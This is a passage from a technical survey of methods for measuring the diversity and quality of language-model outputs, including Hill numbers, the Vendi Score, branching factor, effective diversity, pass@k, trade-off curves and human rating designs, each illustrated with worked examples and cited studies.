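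For programs, a test can replace the classifier. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, ran each program on a fixed set of inputs and put two programs in the same class only if all their outputs matched. This rule is objective, but it ignores method, so two sorting programs that use entirely different algorithms are put in the same class.

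Class counts depend on sample size, which makes policies hard to compare when an evaluator removes bad answers and each policy is left with a different number. Dividing by the number of answers does not fix this. The share of answer pairs that fall into different classes avoids most of the problem. Here that share is 7 out of 10.

If one answer counts as equivalent to a second, and the second to a third, the first and third may still differ. A program that adds an answer to a class whenever it matches one member can therefore group unlike answers together, so the evaluator should read samples from the largest classes.

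### Hill numbers

A plain count gives the same weight to an idea that appears once and an idea that appears fifty times. Ecologists have the same problem with species and use Hill numbers to deal with it. If pᵢ is the share of answers in class i, the Hill number of order q is

D_q = (Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1 − q))

The shares here are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Order 0 gives the plain count, 3. Order 2, which emphasises common classes, gives 2.27. At order 1 the formula breaks down, but its limit is the exponential of the Shannon entropy:

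D₁ = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ) = 2.59

This is the Hill–Shannon number, and it means the set is as diverse as one with 2.59 equally common ideas. Doubling the number of equally common ideas doubles the score, so ratios between scores have a clear meaning.

Quite different sets can have the same effective number. A value near 2 may come from two equally common ideas or from one dominant idea and many rare ones. Schaeffer and colleagues found an effective number of 1.86 for metaphors about time, leaving out the lists, but "river" alone accounted for 85.1% of those answers. Any report of an effective number should also give the share of the most common class.

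### Coverage and rarefaction

A small sample misses rare ideas, and it misses more of them when the policy is more diverse. Drawing the same number of answers from every policy therefore equalizes sampling effort but can still understate how much more diverse one policy is than another.

Ecologists estimate how complete a sample is from the classes that appear only once or twice:

coverage = 1 − (f₁/n) · [(n − 1)f₁ / ((n − 1)f₁ + 2f₂)]

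Here n is the number of items, f₁ the number of classes seen once and f₂ the number seen twice. The five answers about the city have f₁ = 2 and f₂ = 0, so estimated coverage is 1 − 2/5 = 60%, and the next answer has an estimated 40% chance of containing advice not in the sample. The evaluator then rarefies the more complete samples, removing items at random until all samples have the same coverage, and compares their Hill numbers.

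Wright and colleagues applied this method to claims about the world. They gave 27 models 200 differently worded prompts on each of 155 topics, such as democracy, the Berlin Wall and K-pop. A language model split the responses into about 70 million individual claims. The researchers then put two claims in the same class when an NLI classifier labelled each as entailing the other, and broke up very large classes. As a baseline, they processed up to 40 web pages from a Google search on each topic the same way.

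GPT-5, the most diverse model, had an average Hill–Shannon number of 2,621 claims per topic, compared with 3,110 for the search pages, so search was 18.7% more diverse. University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) misreports this as GPT-5 being 18.7% less varied than search, but the correct figure is 15.7%. The true gap is probably larger, because the search samples had low coverage and the researchers often could not reduce the models' samples to match.

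Counting claims also showed differences that average embedding similarity missed. GPT-5 produced more than five times as many effective claims as GPT-4o, but the average cosine similarity of its responses was only 0.2 lower. Smaller models and models that retrieved web pages before answering made more varied claims, but average similarity showed neither pattern.

The method depends heavily on sorting claims into the right classes. When the researchers checked claims that had each been given their own class, about 14% belonged in an existing one. Each mistake adds a spurious single-claim class, which raises the diversity score and lowers the estimated coverage. False claims also count as diversity unless the evaluator removes them.

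High estimated coverage means the sample contains most of what this policy tends to say, even if the policy covers the subject poorly. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter standard, the share of all valid answers that the system gives. When asked repeatedly to write about a famous physicist, the models it tested named only about 6% of the people on a Wikipedia list, most often Einstein. A model that always named Einstein would have a sample coverage of 100%. The stricter standard needs a complete list of valid answers, which rarely exists for stories or advice.

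### The Vendi Score

Stories and opinions often have no clean boundaries between classes. The Vendi Score, which Friedman and Dieng (2022) introduced in *The Vendi Score*, gives an effective number without them. It starts from a matrix K that holds the similarity of every pair of answers, with 1 for each answer compared with itself. If λ₁ to λₙ are the eigenvalues of K/n, then

Vendi Score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

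The score is 1 when all n answers are identical and n when they have nothing in common. If answers have similarity 1 when they are in the same class and 0 otherwise, the score equals the Hill–Shannon number.

In a simple example with four answers, A₁ and A₂ are identical, B₁ and B₂ are identical, and each A answer has similarity s to each B answer.

| | A₁ | A₂ | B₁ | B₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A₁ | 1 | 1 | s | s |
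| A₂ | 1 | 1 | s | s |
| B₁ | s | s | 1 | 1 |
| B₂ | s | s | 1 | 1 |

An eigenvector is a list of weights that the matrix only rescales, and the eigenvalue is the scaling factor. Multiplying K/4 by the weights (1, 1, 1, 1) gives (1 + 1 + s + s)/4 in every row, so one eigenvalue is (1 + s)/2. Multiplying K/4 by (1, 1, −1, −1) gives the same weights times (1 + 1 − s − s)/4, so another eigenvalue is (1 − s)/2. The other two are 0 because each pair consists of duplicates.

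If the pairs are unrelated, s = 0 and the eigenvalues are 0.5 and 0.5. The entropy is ln 2, and the score is exactly 2.0. If s = 0.8, the eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1:

−0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.095 + 0.230 = 0.325, and exp(0.325) = 1.38

Each set contains two ideas that appear equally often. The score fell only because the two ideas have more in common, and answers to the same prompt always have something in common. In Schaeffer and colleagues' stricter baseline, different ideas for the same prompt have a similarity of about 0.70. Sixteen answers, each with a different idea, would have a Vendi Score of 3.9 if every pair had that similarity, and 15.0 if every pair had a similarity of 0.11, which is typical of answers to unrelated prompts.

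Karouzos and colleagues report an average score of about 3.4 for the Olmo 3 base model and 1.8 for the final aligned models. On GSM8K the score was 1.3, and they conclude that 16 answers there carry essentially no more semantic diversity than one. That conclusion is too strong, because solutions to one school maths problem share the same numbers and story even when their methods differ. If half the solutions used one method and half another, and the similarity between the methods was 0.95, the score would be only 1.12. The fall from the base model to the aligned models is still informative, but the scores don't count distinct ideas.

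A more sensitive similarity function reduces the compression. A Gaussian kernel turns a cosine similarity s into exp(−(1 − s)/σ²), and a smaller bandwidth σ gives small differences more weight. With s = 0.8, the four answers score 1.80 at σ = 0.5 and 1.99 at σ = 0.3. *Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?* (2024) describes the bandwidth as directly controlling how sensitive the score is to clusters in the data. A very small bandwidth would make every rewording look like a new idea, so the evaluator should set the bandwidth in advance, using pairs of answers known to express the same idea or different ideas.

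A measure can also mislead if it removes what the answers share and counts only the directions in which they vary. In Schaeffer and colleagues' test of twelve topics, the answers about time were the most similar, yet time scored among the most diverse topics on two measures that count directions. The answers were close to "river", but their small differences pointed in many directions.

The Vendi Score's main advantage over average distance is that it detects duplicates. The two identical pairs with s = 0 score 2.0, while four answers with a similarity of 1/3 between every pair have the same average similarity but score 3.46. Friedman and Dieng found a real example among programs that generate molecules. One program ranked among the most diverse by average distance but last by the Vendi Score, because it produced clusters of identical or nearly identical molecules.

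As with Hill numbers, the score has versions of different order q, for which *Vendi Information Gain* (2025) gives the formula:

VS_q = (Σ λᵢ^q)^(1/(1 − q))

For the eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.1, the Vendi Score is 1.60 at order 0.5 and 1.11 at infinite order. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) recommends orders between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring diversity, because they are more sensitive to rare items. It recommends infinite order for finding duplicates.

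With the similarities assumed earlier, the five answers about the city have a Vendi Score of 1.96, compared with a Hill–Shannon number of 2.59. The embedding model gives the answers with opposite advice a similarity of 0.90, so the Vendi Score wrongly treats them as nearly identical. Karouzos and colleagues note that their Vendi Scores and mean embedding distances can't independently confirm each other, because both are computed from the same similarities.

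### Token entropy and the branching factor

An evaluator with access to the model's probabilities can measure how many choices it has while writing. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, call the result the branching factor:

B = exp(H/N)

The branching factor is calculated from H, the entropy of the whole response, and N, its length in tokens. A branching factor of 3 means that the next token at a typical step is as uncertain as a choice among three equally likely tokens. The estimate uses 50 sampled responses per prompt. For short responses, it averages the entropy of the token probabilities at each step. For long ones, it uses the probability of the sampled text, which takes less computation.

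In the Llama models studied, alignment reduced the branching factor two- to fivefold overall, and at the start of a response it sometimes fell from 12 to 1.2. The branching factor also tends to fall as a response gets longer, so a model that writes more may look more concentrated for that reason alone. Comparing models at the same positions in the text avoids this problem.

Entropy and branching factor measure variation in tokens, which may reflect different wording rather than different ideas. Suppose a policy picks one of two equally likely stories with its first token and then writes 99 more tokens with no further choice. Its entropy is ln 2 and its branching factor is 1.007. Another policy always tells the same story but picks between two equally likely synonyms at ten of the 100 positions. Its branching factor is 1.072, so it scores as more diverse even though only its wording varies.

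The measure is most useful for finding where in a response a policy's likely next tokens narrow to a few. It requires token probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide in full. Models that split text into tokens differently are also hard to compare, because a token covers a different amount of text in each.

### Why wording and meaning can move in opposite directions

Karouzos and colleagues compared stories from the Olmo 3 base model and its Think version on WritingPrompts, a set of story prompts. They found that the Think version's stories were much more varied by EAD, which rose from 0.23 to 0.80, but much less varied by mean embedding distance, which fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

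Karouzos and colleagues explain that aligned models express the same content in varied wording. This is possible even with a low branching factor. At 1.2 choices per token, a 300-token story has the equivalent of about 10²⁴ equally likely versions, so a model can use the same plot every time and almost never write the same text twice.

Repetition inside each answer is probably another reason. Distinct-n and EAD pool all the words, so a phrase repeated within one answer lowers the score just as a phrase repeated across answers does. Suppose a base model gives 16 answers, each a sentence of ten different words repeated ten times, and no two answers share a word. Distinct-1 is only 160/1,600, or 0.10. An aligned model that tells one plot 16 times in fluent prose can easily score higher. The base model's stories were far apart in embedding distance, so much of the repetition behind its low EAD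 may well have been inside single stories.

An evaluator can test this with a measure that *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) calls seq-rep-n. It is the share of n-grams within one answer that are repeats:

seq-rep-n = 1 − different n-grams in the answer / all n-grams in the answer

If this falls sharply after alignment, part of the rise in EAD comes from less repetitive writing and not from greater variety between answers.

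Shypula and colleagues found the opposite pattern in code generation, where preference optimisation, especially reinforcement learning, was associated with less variety in wording and program structure but no loss of variety in what the programs computed. For example, training can standardise how a model writes loops without narrowing the range of problems its programs solve. In creative writing, they found that variety in wording increased.

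Measures of wording and meaning also disagree when comparing different models. Qiu and colleagues compared 18 models using a score that is 1 when answers from two different models are as similar as answers from the same model, and 0 when they are as different as random pairs. The score was 0.91 with embeddings, which compare overall meaning, and 0.34 with BLEU, which measures shared phrases. Mixing these models would therefore add much more variety in wording than in meaning.

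### Matching the measure to the question

| Measure | Score for the five answers | Question it can answer | What can mislead it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-1 and EAD | 0.60 for both | Do the answers keep using the same words? | Paraphrases, repetition within an answer and, for distinct-n, length |
| Self-BLEU | 0.55 (lower is more diverse) | Do the answers copy one another's phrases? | Opposites in similar wording, phrase length, number of answers |
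| Mean embedding distance | 0.25 | Are the answers far apart in overall meaning? | Shared topic, negation, groups of duplicates |
| NLI diversity | 1.0 (neutral on average) | Do the answers contradict one another? | Entailments that cancel contradictions, incoherent answers |
| Class count | 3 | How many different ideas appear? | Sample size, errors in sorting |
| Hill–Shannon number | 2.59 | How many ideas are there, given how common each is? | Errors in sorting, unequal coverage |
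| Estimated coverage | 60% | How much of what this policy tends to say is in the sample? | False one-off classes |
| Vendi Score | 1.96 | How many distinct answers are there when classes are unclear? | Similarity that all on-topic answers share, choice of kernel |
| Branching factor | Needs token probabilities | How much choice does the policy have at each step? | Synonyms, length, different tokens |

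## Measuring quality and combining it with diversity

A class count or a Vendi Score rises as much for a useless new answer as for a good one, so an evaluator also needs a quality score for each answer and a rule for combining quality with diversity. The choice of score or rule can change which policy ranks higher.

### Where quality scores come from

Quality scores are most dependable when a program can check the answer. An unusual solution passes as easily as a common one. But a check covers only part of what makes an answer good. A maths solution can reach the right number by an invalid method, and code can pass every test but fail on an untested input. Most open-ended tasks have no such check.

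Evaluators often use a reward model to score stories and advice. These scores have no natural unit, so *NoveltyBench* converted them to a scale from 1 to 10, using GPT-4's ratings as a guide. A reward model also learns the preferences of the people whose judgments it was trained on, including their preferences for length, tone and layout. A policy trained on similar preferences will tend to write in the style that scores well. If the same reward model is used to train and evaluate the policy, some of the measured quality may only show that the policy has learned to score well on that model. *NoveltyBench* used a reward model built on Gemma 2, and the three Gemma 2 models were the top three of 20 on the benchmark's combined score. The paper did not test whether the shared origin raised their scores.

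The third option is to ask a language model to rate each answer or pick the better of two. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) lists known biases in such judges, which can be swayed by an answer's position, length or sentiment, and often favour their own answers.

A judge's favouritism towards its own model family is hard to measure because that family may really be better. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) compare the families' answers to 194 prompts. No judge rated its own answers. Simply comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others made Qwen look heavily biased (+0.160) and Yi unbiased (−0.004), mostly because Qwen's answers were stronger and Yi's weaker.

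The researchers then kept the answers fixed and compared the judges. Qwen's answers received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other three, while Yi's received 49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the other three. Both families gained 7.6 percentage points from a judge in their own family. Across the four families, the gain ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points, and it did not shrink when the researchers controlled for blind human ratings.

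Familiarity seems to explain much of the same-family effect. On average, a judge gave tokens in its own family's answers about twice the probability of tokens in other families' answers. Accounting for this difference reduced the effect by 61%, although that does not prove familiarity was the cause.

A judge's preference for predictable text would also distort the trade-off between quality and diversity, because the more diverse policy would lose quality points for giving unusual answers. Awuni and colleagues compared model families, not common and rare answers from one model, so their study does not settle whether this happens. An evaluator can test for it by taking answers that people rate as equally good and checking whether the judge scores the common ones higher.

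Swapping the order of the two answers changed the winner in 55.4% of Awuni and colleagues' comparisons, so it is worth running both orders and averaging the results. Hiding which model wrote each answer helps much less. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical questions, found that every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and that the effect was slightly smaller when the names were shown. Judges also differ in how they treat their own model family. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that Gemma and Llama judges favoured their own families by 3.8% and 2.6%, while a Qwen judge was 2.8% harsher on its own. The safest choice is a panel of judges from several families, none related to the policies under test.

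### Counting only the answers that pass

The simplest way to combine the two measurements is effective diversity, expressed here as a share of the sample:

effective diversity = different kinds among the passing answers / all answers drawn

Suppose a base model gives ten different answers, of which only four are valid, while an aligned model gives ten valid answers that fall into six kinds. The base model scores higher on a plain count of different answers, by 10 to 6, but the aligned model scores higher on effective diversity, by 0.6 to 0.4.

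The result of the comparison depends on the score an answer needs to count as valid. Suppose a rater scored each answer from 0 to 10, and valid answers were those that scored at least 6. The base model's answers scored 9, 9, 8, 7, 5, 4, 4, 2, 2 and 1. The aligned model gave one kind of answer four times and another twice, and all six of these answers scored 8. It gave four other kinds once each, and these scored 7, 7, 6 and 6.

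| Minimum score | Kinds from the base model | Kinds from the aligned model | More diverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 6 | Base |
| 4 | 7 | 6 | Base |
| 5 | 5 | 6 | Aligned |
| 6 | 4 | 6 | Aligned |
| 7 | 4 | 4 | Tie |
| 8 | 3 | 2 | Base |
| 9 | 2 | 0 | Base |

The aligned model wins only at thresholds of 5 and 6. A novelist who wants just one brilliant idea should prefer this base model, while someone who needs several usable suggestions should prefer the aligned one. The evaluator should choose the main threshold based on what users would accept, before seeing the results, and also report the counts at several other thresholds.

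### The study by Shypula and colleagues

Shypula and colleagues used effective diversity to test the common belief that preference optimisation makes models less diverse. Their main experiment used 108 open-ended programming tasks adapted from competition problems. Each prompt described an input, such as a list of groups of four real numbers, and asked for a function to process it, without stating what the function should compute. They drew 32 programs per task, or 3,456 for each model and prompt style. A program was valid if it ran without an error and returned something on every test input. They counted valid programs with matching outputs as one kind.

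They also collected stories for 100 prompts from WritingPrompts. GPT-4.1-mini rated the quality of the stories and the similarity of sampled pairs, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Stories have no sharp line between valid and invalid, so the researchers weighted each pair by quality:

effective difference = quality of A × quality of B × (1 − similarity of A and B)

The researchers tested Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 in two sizes each, and Tulu 2 and Tulu 3, which other developers had trained from the same base models. This let them compare training methods while holding the base model, size and prompt style fixed. They report each difference as Cohen's d, which is measured in standard deviations. A value above 0.8 usually counts as large.

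| Comparison | Programs, raw diversity | Programs, effective diversity | Stories, raw diversity | Stories, effective diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From base to supervised fine-tuning | −0.42 | +1.36 | −2.61 | +1.66 |
| From base to preference-tuned (DPO or reinforcement learning) | −2.29 | +1.29 | −4.58 | +1.53 |
| From supervised fine-tuning to DPO | −1.52 | +0.39 | −1.61 | +0.96 |
| From supervised fine-tuning to reinforcement learning | −2.29 | +2.49 | −4.67 | +2.76 |

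Raw diversity here is the distance between embeddings when the outputs are programs, and the judge's similarity rating when they are stories. Preference-tuned models had lower raw diversity than base or supervised models, but higher effective diversity. For programs, the gain in effective diversity from supervised fine-tuning to DPO was not statistically significant.

The preference-tuned models did better than the supervised ones on programs because many more of their programs ran. Among valid programs alone, they produced more duplicates than the supervised models did (d = −1.31).

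The validity check was lenient. A function that ignores its input and returns 7 is valid, and one that returns 8 counts as a different output. The researchers also ran a stricter version in which the output had to be a list of fewer than 1,000 whole numbers, and preference-tuned models still beat supervised ones (d = +1.04).

The evidence from stories is weaker than the table suggests, because the raw scores in the paper's appendix don't match it. The scores below are for Llama 3.1 and models derived from it, with no examples in the prompt, and are multiplied by 100.

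| Version | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.9 | 18.0 |
| Tulu 3, supervised fine-tuning | 19.8 | 22.8 |
| Tulu 3, reinforcement learning | 19.0 | 16.0 |
| Meta's Instruct version | 6.0 | 11.3 |

Supervised fine-tuning raised effective diversity at both sizes, but reinforcement learning did not add to it. Meta's preference-tuned models scored below the base models.

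The two smaller Tulu models score about the same because the formula squares quality. The supervised model had an average quality of 0.59 and a raw diversity of 0.60, and 0.59² × 0.60 = 0.21. The model trained with reinforcement learning had 0.91 and 0.25, and 0.91² × 0.25 is also 0.21. Without the squaring, the supervised model would lead by 0.35 to 0.23. In a smaller test with ten brainstorming prompts, preference tuning again gave no clear gain over supervised fine-tuning. The finding is therefore well supported for programs, but for stories it depends on the model and the weight given to quality.

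Anyone reusing the method should also check how it treats pairs in which only one program is valid. The formula in the paper's main text counts these pairs as different and scores them 1, while the appendix scores them 0. For five identical valid programs and five broken ones, the main-text formula gives 25 of the 45 pairs a score of 1, for an average of 0.56. The appendix rule gives an average of 0, which is the better choice because the set contains only one working idea.

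### Multiplying quality by diversity

A threshold treats a barely acceptable answer and an excellent one alike. Nguyen and Dieng (2024), in *Quality-Weighted Vendi Scores and Their Application to Diverse Experimental Design*, avoid this by multiplying:

quality-weighted Vendi Score = average quality × Vendi Score

In the ten-answer example, suppose different kinds have a similarity of 0. The base model's Vendi Score is then 10, and the aligned model's is 5.0 because some of its answers repeat. If quality is the rater's score divided by ten, the base model scores higher, with 0.51 × 10 = 5.1 against 0.74 × 5.0 = 3.7. If quality is 1 for a valid answer and 0 for an invalid one, the aligned model scores higher, with 5.0 against 4.0.

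Rankings by the product of quality and diversity also depend on the zero point of the quality scale. Suppose one system has an average quality of 0.2 and a Vendi Score of 6, and another has 0.5 and 3. The second ranks higher, with a product of 1.5 against 1.2. Adding 1 to every quality score reverses the order, with 7.2 for the first and 4.5 for the second. Reward models can give negative scores, which an evaluator would have to shift before multiplying. *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization* (2025) notes that the score is meaningful only if average quality is non-negative, and reports it as 0 when average quality is negative.

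A more basic weakness is that bad answers can raise the quality-weighted Vendi Score. Ten copies of one perfect answer score 1.0. Replacing five of the copies with five different useless answers raises the score to 2.2, although there is still only one distinct good answer. This contradicts Nguyen and Dieng's interpretation of the score as the effective number of high-quality samples. Computing the ordinary Vendi Score on the passing answers alone fixes the problem, and Nguyen and Dieng use this version to measure success in searches for rare valuable items.

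Another option is to score a population of policies by adding up their qualities and subtracting a redundancy penalty for each pair, as Hedayatian and colleagues do. The penalty is largest when both policies are good and behave alike. A policy with a quality near 0 adds almost nothing to the score, however unusual its behaviour.

### Scores based on what a user gains

*NoveltyBench*'s combined score starts from a user who looks at answers one at a time. After each answer the user asks for another with probability p, called patience, and otherwise stops. An answer that repeats an earlier kind is worth nothing. A new kind is worth its quality score u, from 1 to 10:

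utility = (1 − p)/(1 − pᵏ) · Σ pⁱ⁻¹ · uᵢ, counting only answers i that are new

The fraction at the front keeps the result on the same scale as u. With the developers' values of k = 10 and p = 0.8, a model that gives the same perfect answer ten times scores 2.24.

The user's patience can determine the result. The table gives the formula's values for the ten-answer example, averaged over every order in which the user might see the answers.

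| Patience | Base model | Aligned model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the user reads one answer) | 5.1 | 7.4 |
| 0.5 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| 0.8 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| 0.9 | 5.1 | 4.6 |

The developers tested 20 aligned models on 1,100 prompts at temperature 1. Llama 3.2 1B averaged 6.74 distinct answers out of ten, the most of any model, but its utility was only 2.81. GPT-4o averaged 2.88 distinct answers and had a utility of 3.27. The 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model had the highest utility, 4.63, though the reward model may have favoured it. Within the Gemma 2 and Llama 3 families, larger models had higher utility when patience was 0 but lost it faster as patience rose.

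The metric's assumptions about the user fit someone browsing for names or gift ideas. They fit less well for someone who wants the single best story, because a fourth good answer still raises the score after a perfect one.

### The chance that at least one attempt succeeds

When a program can check the answers, the user may need only one success. The measure pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts passes. If n sampled answers to a problem include c that pass, the estimate is

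pass@k = 1 − (ways to choose k answers from the n − c failures) / (ways to choose k answers from all n)

and the evaluator averages it over the problems. In the ten-answer example, the base model has a pass@1 of 40% and a pass@3 of 83%, while the aligned model has 100% on both. If success requires a score of 9, the base model's pass@3 is 53% and the aligned model's is 0.

Comparing pass@1 with pass@k shows how a policy's successes are spread across problems. Suppose one policy solves each of two problems half the time, and another always solves the first and never the second. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but the first policy's pass@10 is 99.9%, while the second's is still 50%.

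*Free Lunch for Pass@k?* (2026) plots pass@1 against pass@16 for a sampling method that makes the answers in a batch differ more from one another. On HumanEval, a moderate push toward diversity raised pass@16 without lowering pass@1. On GSM8K, pass@16 also rose, but pass@1 fell.

pass@k isn't a measure of diversity among good answers. A policy that always gives the same correct solution scores 100% at every k. Guessing can also inflate the score. On a question with four options, random guesses include the right one within 16 attempts 99% of the time.

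### Trade-off curves

Each of these scores describes a policy at one sampling setting, while a trade-off curve covers many.

The method comes from research on generative adversarial networks (GANs), here text generators trained to fool a second network that tries to detect their output. Many GAN papers reported better quality than ordinary language models but ignored diversity. Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (2018) showed in *Language GANs Falling Short* that an ordinary model could beat the GANs on quality if its temperature was lowered. On a synthetic task with an exact quality measure, where lower is better, four GAN variants scored between 6.91 and 8.74. The ordinary model scored 9.40 at temperature 1, 5.50 at 0.4 and 4.58 close to 0, where a model gives nearly the same sentence every time. The ordinary model was also better throughout when the researchers compared whole curves of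 quality against diversity.

Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, applied the idea to sampling methods. They defined the goal as

G = Q + λH

where Q is the average human rating, H the entropy of the output and λ the value placed on diversity. Crowdworkers rated nearly 10,000 continuations written by GPT-2. When diversity mattered most, all the common sampling methods did about equally well. When quality mattered more, top-p sampling did best.

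Zhang and colleagues also found that the sentences to which GPT-2 assigned the highest probability were often poor because they were repetitive. This is a problem for studies that measure quality by predictability. *Continuous Diffusion Scales Competitively with Discrete Diffusion for Language* (2026) notes that collapsed output can get an artificially good score on such a measure, and *Spherical Brownian Diffusion for Language Modeling* (2026) reports predictability alongside entropy for the same reason.

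The table shows the quality that three invented systems reach at equal levels of diversity.

| Effective number of ideas | Quality of A | Quality of B | Quality of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.60 |

Suppose system A dominates system B, meaning that A has higher quality at every level of diversity. A single score that combines quality and diversity can still rank B higher if a study tests them at different temperatures. For example, the study might test A at a low temperature, where it produces two distinct ideas, and B at a high temperature, where it produces five. Multiplying quality by diversity gives A 1.90 and B 3.10, but A would have scored 3.75 at a higher temperature. The product ranks the two tested settings correctly, but the result reflects the choice of temperatures more than the difference between the systems.

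The curves of A and C cross, so C is better for users who need two ideas and A is better for those who need three or more. Ranking them by a single score requires an assumption about how much diversity is worth. Under Zhang and colleagues' formula, with H as the logarithm of the effective number of ideas, C scores higher when λ is below about 0.20 and A scores higher when it is above that.

Comparing the areas under the curves does not avoid this choice, because the result depends on the reference point. *Controlling the Diversity-Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models* (2026) uses hypervolume, the area covered by all combinations of diversity and quality that exceed a reference point on both axes and that at least one of the system's points matches or beats on both axes. With a reference point of one idea and a quality of 0.5, A scores 1.35 and C scores 1.06. Raising the reference quality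 to 0.8 reverses the order, with C at 0.26 and A at 0.25. The paper sets its reference point at the lower quality and the lower diversity of the base and aligned models at temperature 1, and resamples the 500 inputs to estimate the margin of error. Hypervolume is a useful summary when one curve is above the other throughout, but when the curves cross, the evaluator should report where they cross and which system is better on each side.

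The choice of measures can also change which model or method looks better. *Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019) found its GAN slightly better than an ordinary model on a curve based on embeddings, but the ordinary model appeared more diverse on a pair of scores based on language models. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) compared sampling methods for creative writing on three models and four datasets and found that no method was best on every measure.

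*One Model, Many Modes* also found that raising the temperature added little diversity under ordinary sampling. An aligned model's curve may therefore end before it reaches the diversity of a base model or a mixture, so their quality can't be compared at the same level of diversity. In that case, the evaluator should report the highest diversity each system reaches at an acceptable quality rather than extrapolate the shorter curve.

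## Using human judges to check the metrics

An automatic diversity score is useful only if it tracks differences that readers notice. The natural way to check this is to ask people, but what we can learn from them depends on the question they are asked and how many model outputs they see at once.

### What to ask

| Question | What the rater sees | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
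| How good is this answer? | One answer | Quality | No information about repetition |
| How similar are these two answers? | A pair | Whether a similarity measure matches people's judgement | Sixteen answers make 120 pairs |
| Which of two answers is closer to a third? | Three answers | Whose answers resemble whose | The result depends on the choice of sources |
| How varied is this set? | Five to ten answers | Diversity per prompt | Poor answers pull the rating down |
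| Which set is more varied? | Two sets | Which of two policies is more diverse | No fixed scale |
| Which set would you rather have? | Two sets | Whether extra variety makes up for lower quality | Mixes quality and diversity |

In *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025), participants compared two models' sets of four answers on 18 prompts and rated which set was more diverse on a scale from 0 to 1. Asking people which set they prefer comes closest to what a developer needs to know. But people may prefer a set because its answers are better or because they are more varied, so raters should also score quality and variety separately.

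### Why a rater who sees one answer misses the collapse

Suppose people answer a prompt in ten equally common ways, all of them good. One policy gives each answer 10% of the time, and another always gives the same one. A rater who sees a single answer from each policy will score them equally, because a person could have written either. Adding raters or prompts won't reveal the difference. A rater who sees five answers from each policy at once can tell them apart, because the second policy always produces five copies of the same answer, while the first does so about once in 10,000 sets.

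Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019), in *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation*, made this argument and proposed a way around it called HUSE. A classifier tries to tell human texts from machine texts using two numbers for each text. One is how typical people find it, averaged over 20 crowdworkers. The other is the logarithm of the probability the policy gives it, divided by its length. HUSE is twice the classifier's error rate, so it is 1 when the classifier can only guess and 0 when it is always right. HUSE-Q is the same score computed from the human ratings alone, and the diversity part is

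HUSE-D = 1 + HUSE − HUSE-Q

For the collapsed policy, a classifier that uses only the ratings has an error rate of 50%, so HUSE-Q is 1. A classifier that also uses the policy's probabilities labels the favourite answer as machine-written and the other nine as human. It is wrong only when a person wrote the favourite, which happens for 5% of all texts if half of them are human. HUSE and HUSE-D are therefore both 0.10.

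Hashimoto and colleagues tested language models of the time at two temperatures.

| Task | Temperature | HUSE-Q | HUSE-D | HUSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News headlines | 1.0 | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.53 |
| News headlines | 0.7 | 0.92 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Casual conversation | 1.0 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Casual conversation | 0.7 | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

Lowering the temperature greatly improved the models' human ratings, but it also made the models unlikely to write many of the things people write, which the ratings did not measure. For example, raters scored the human headline "NFL's Bills shake up front office" as highly as the model's own, but the model had almost no chance of producing the human one.

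HUSE is hard to use with current chat models because it requires the policy's probabilities and a set of human answers, and its original tests covered only single sentences. It also penalises any difference from the human answers, so a model would lose points even for answers rated higher than the human ones.

### Metrics tested on sets of known diversity

Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, showed raters whole sets of responses from the two tests that Stasaski and Hearst later reused. For the content test, crowdworkers wrote five different responses to a prompt and then rephrased one of them five times. Other crowdworkers rated how varied each set was, and each set received ten ratings. The table shows how strongly each score correlates with whether a set had varied content.

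| Score | Story endings | Replies to comments | Three-word openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-n | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Embedding distance (Sentence-BERT) | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| People rating the whole set | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.78 |

Human judges did best on all three tasks, but only narrowly on replies. With the best cut-off, their ratings sorted 81% of the reply sets correctly, compared with 79% for embedding distance.

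Having judges rate a whole set of responses worked better than having them rate every pair within it. For responses generated at different temperatures, whole-set ratings had a correlation of 0.81 with temperature, compared with 0.74 for pair ratings, which cost three times as much. To limit that cost, the pair ratings covered only five responses per set, and this may have contributed to their lower correlation.

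Asking judges specifically about content brought little gain over asking about diversity in general. Their ratings of form also correlated with variety of content, at 0.35 to 0.56, although the writers had tried to vary their wording in both kinds of set. This may be partly because, as Tevet and Berant note, it is almost impossible to change what a text says without changing how it says it.

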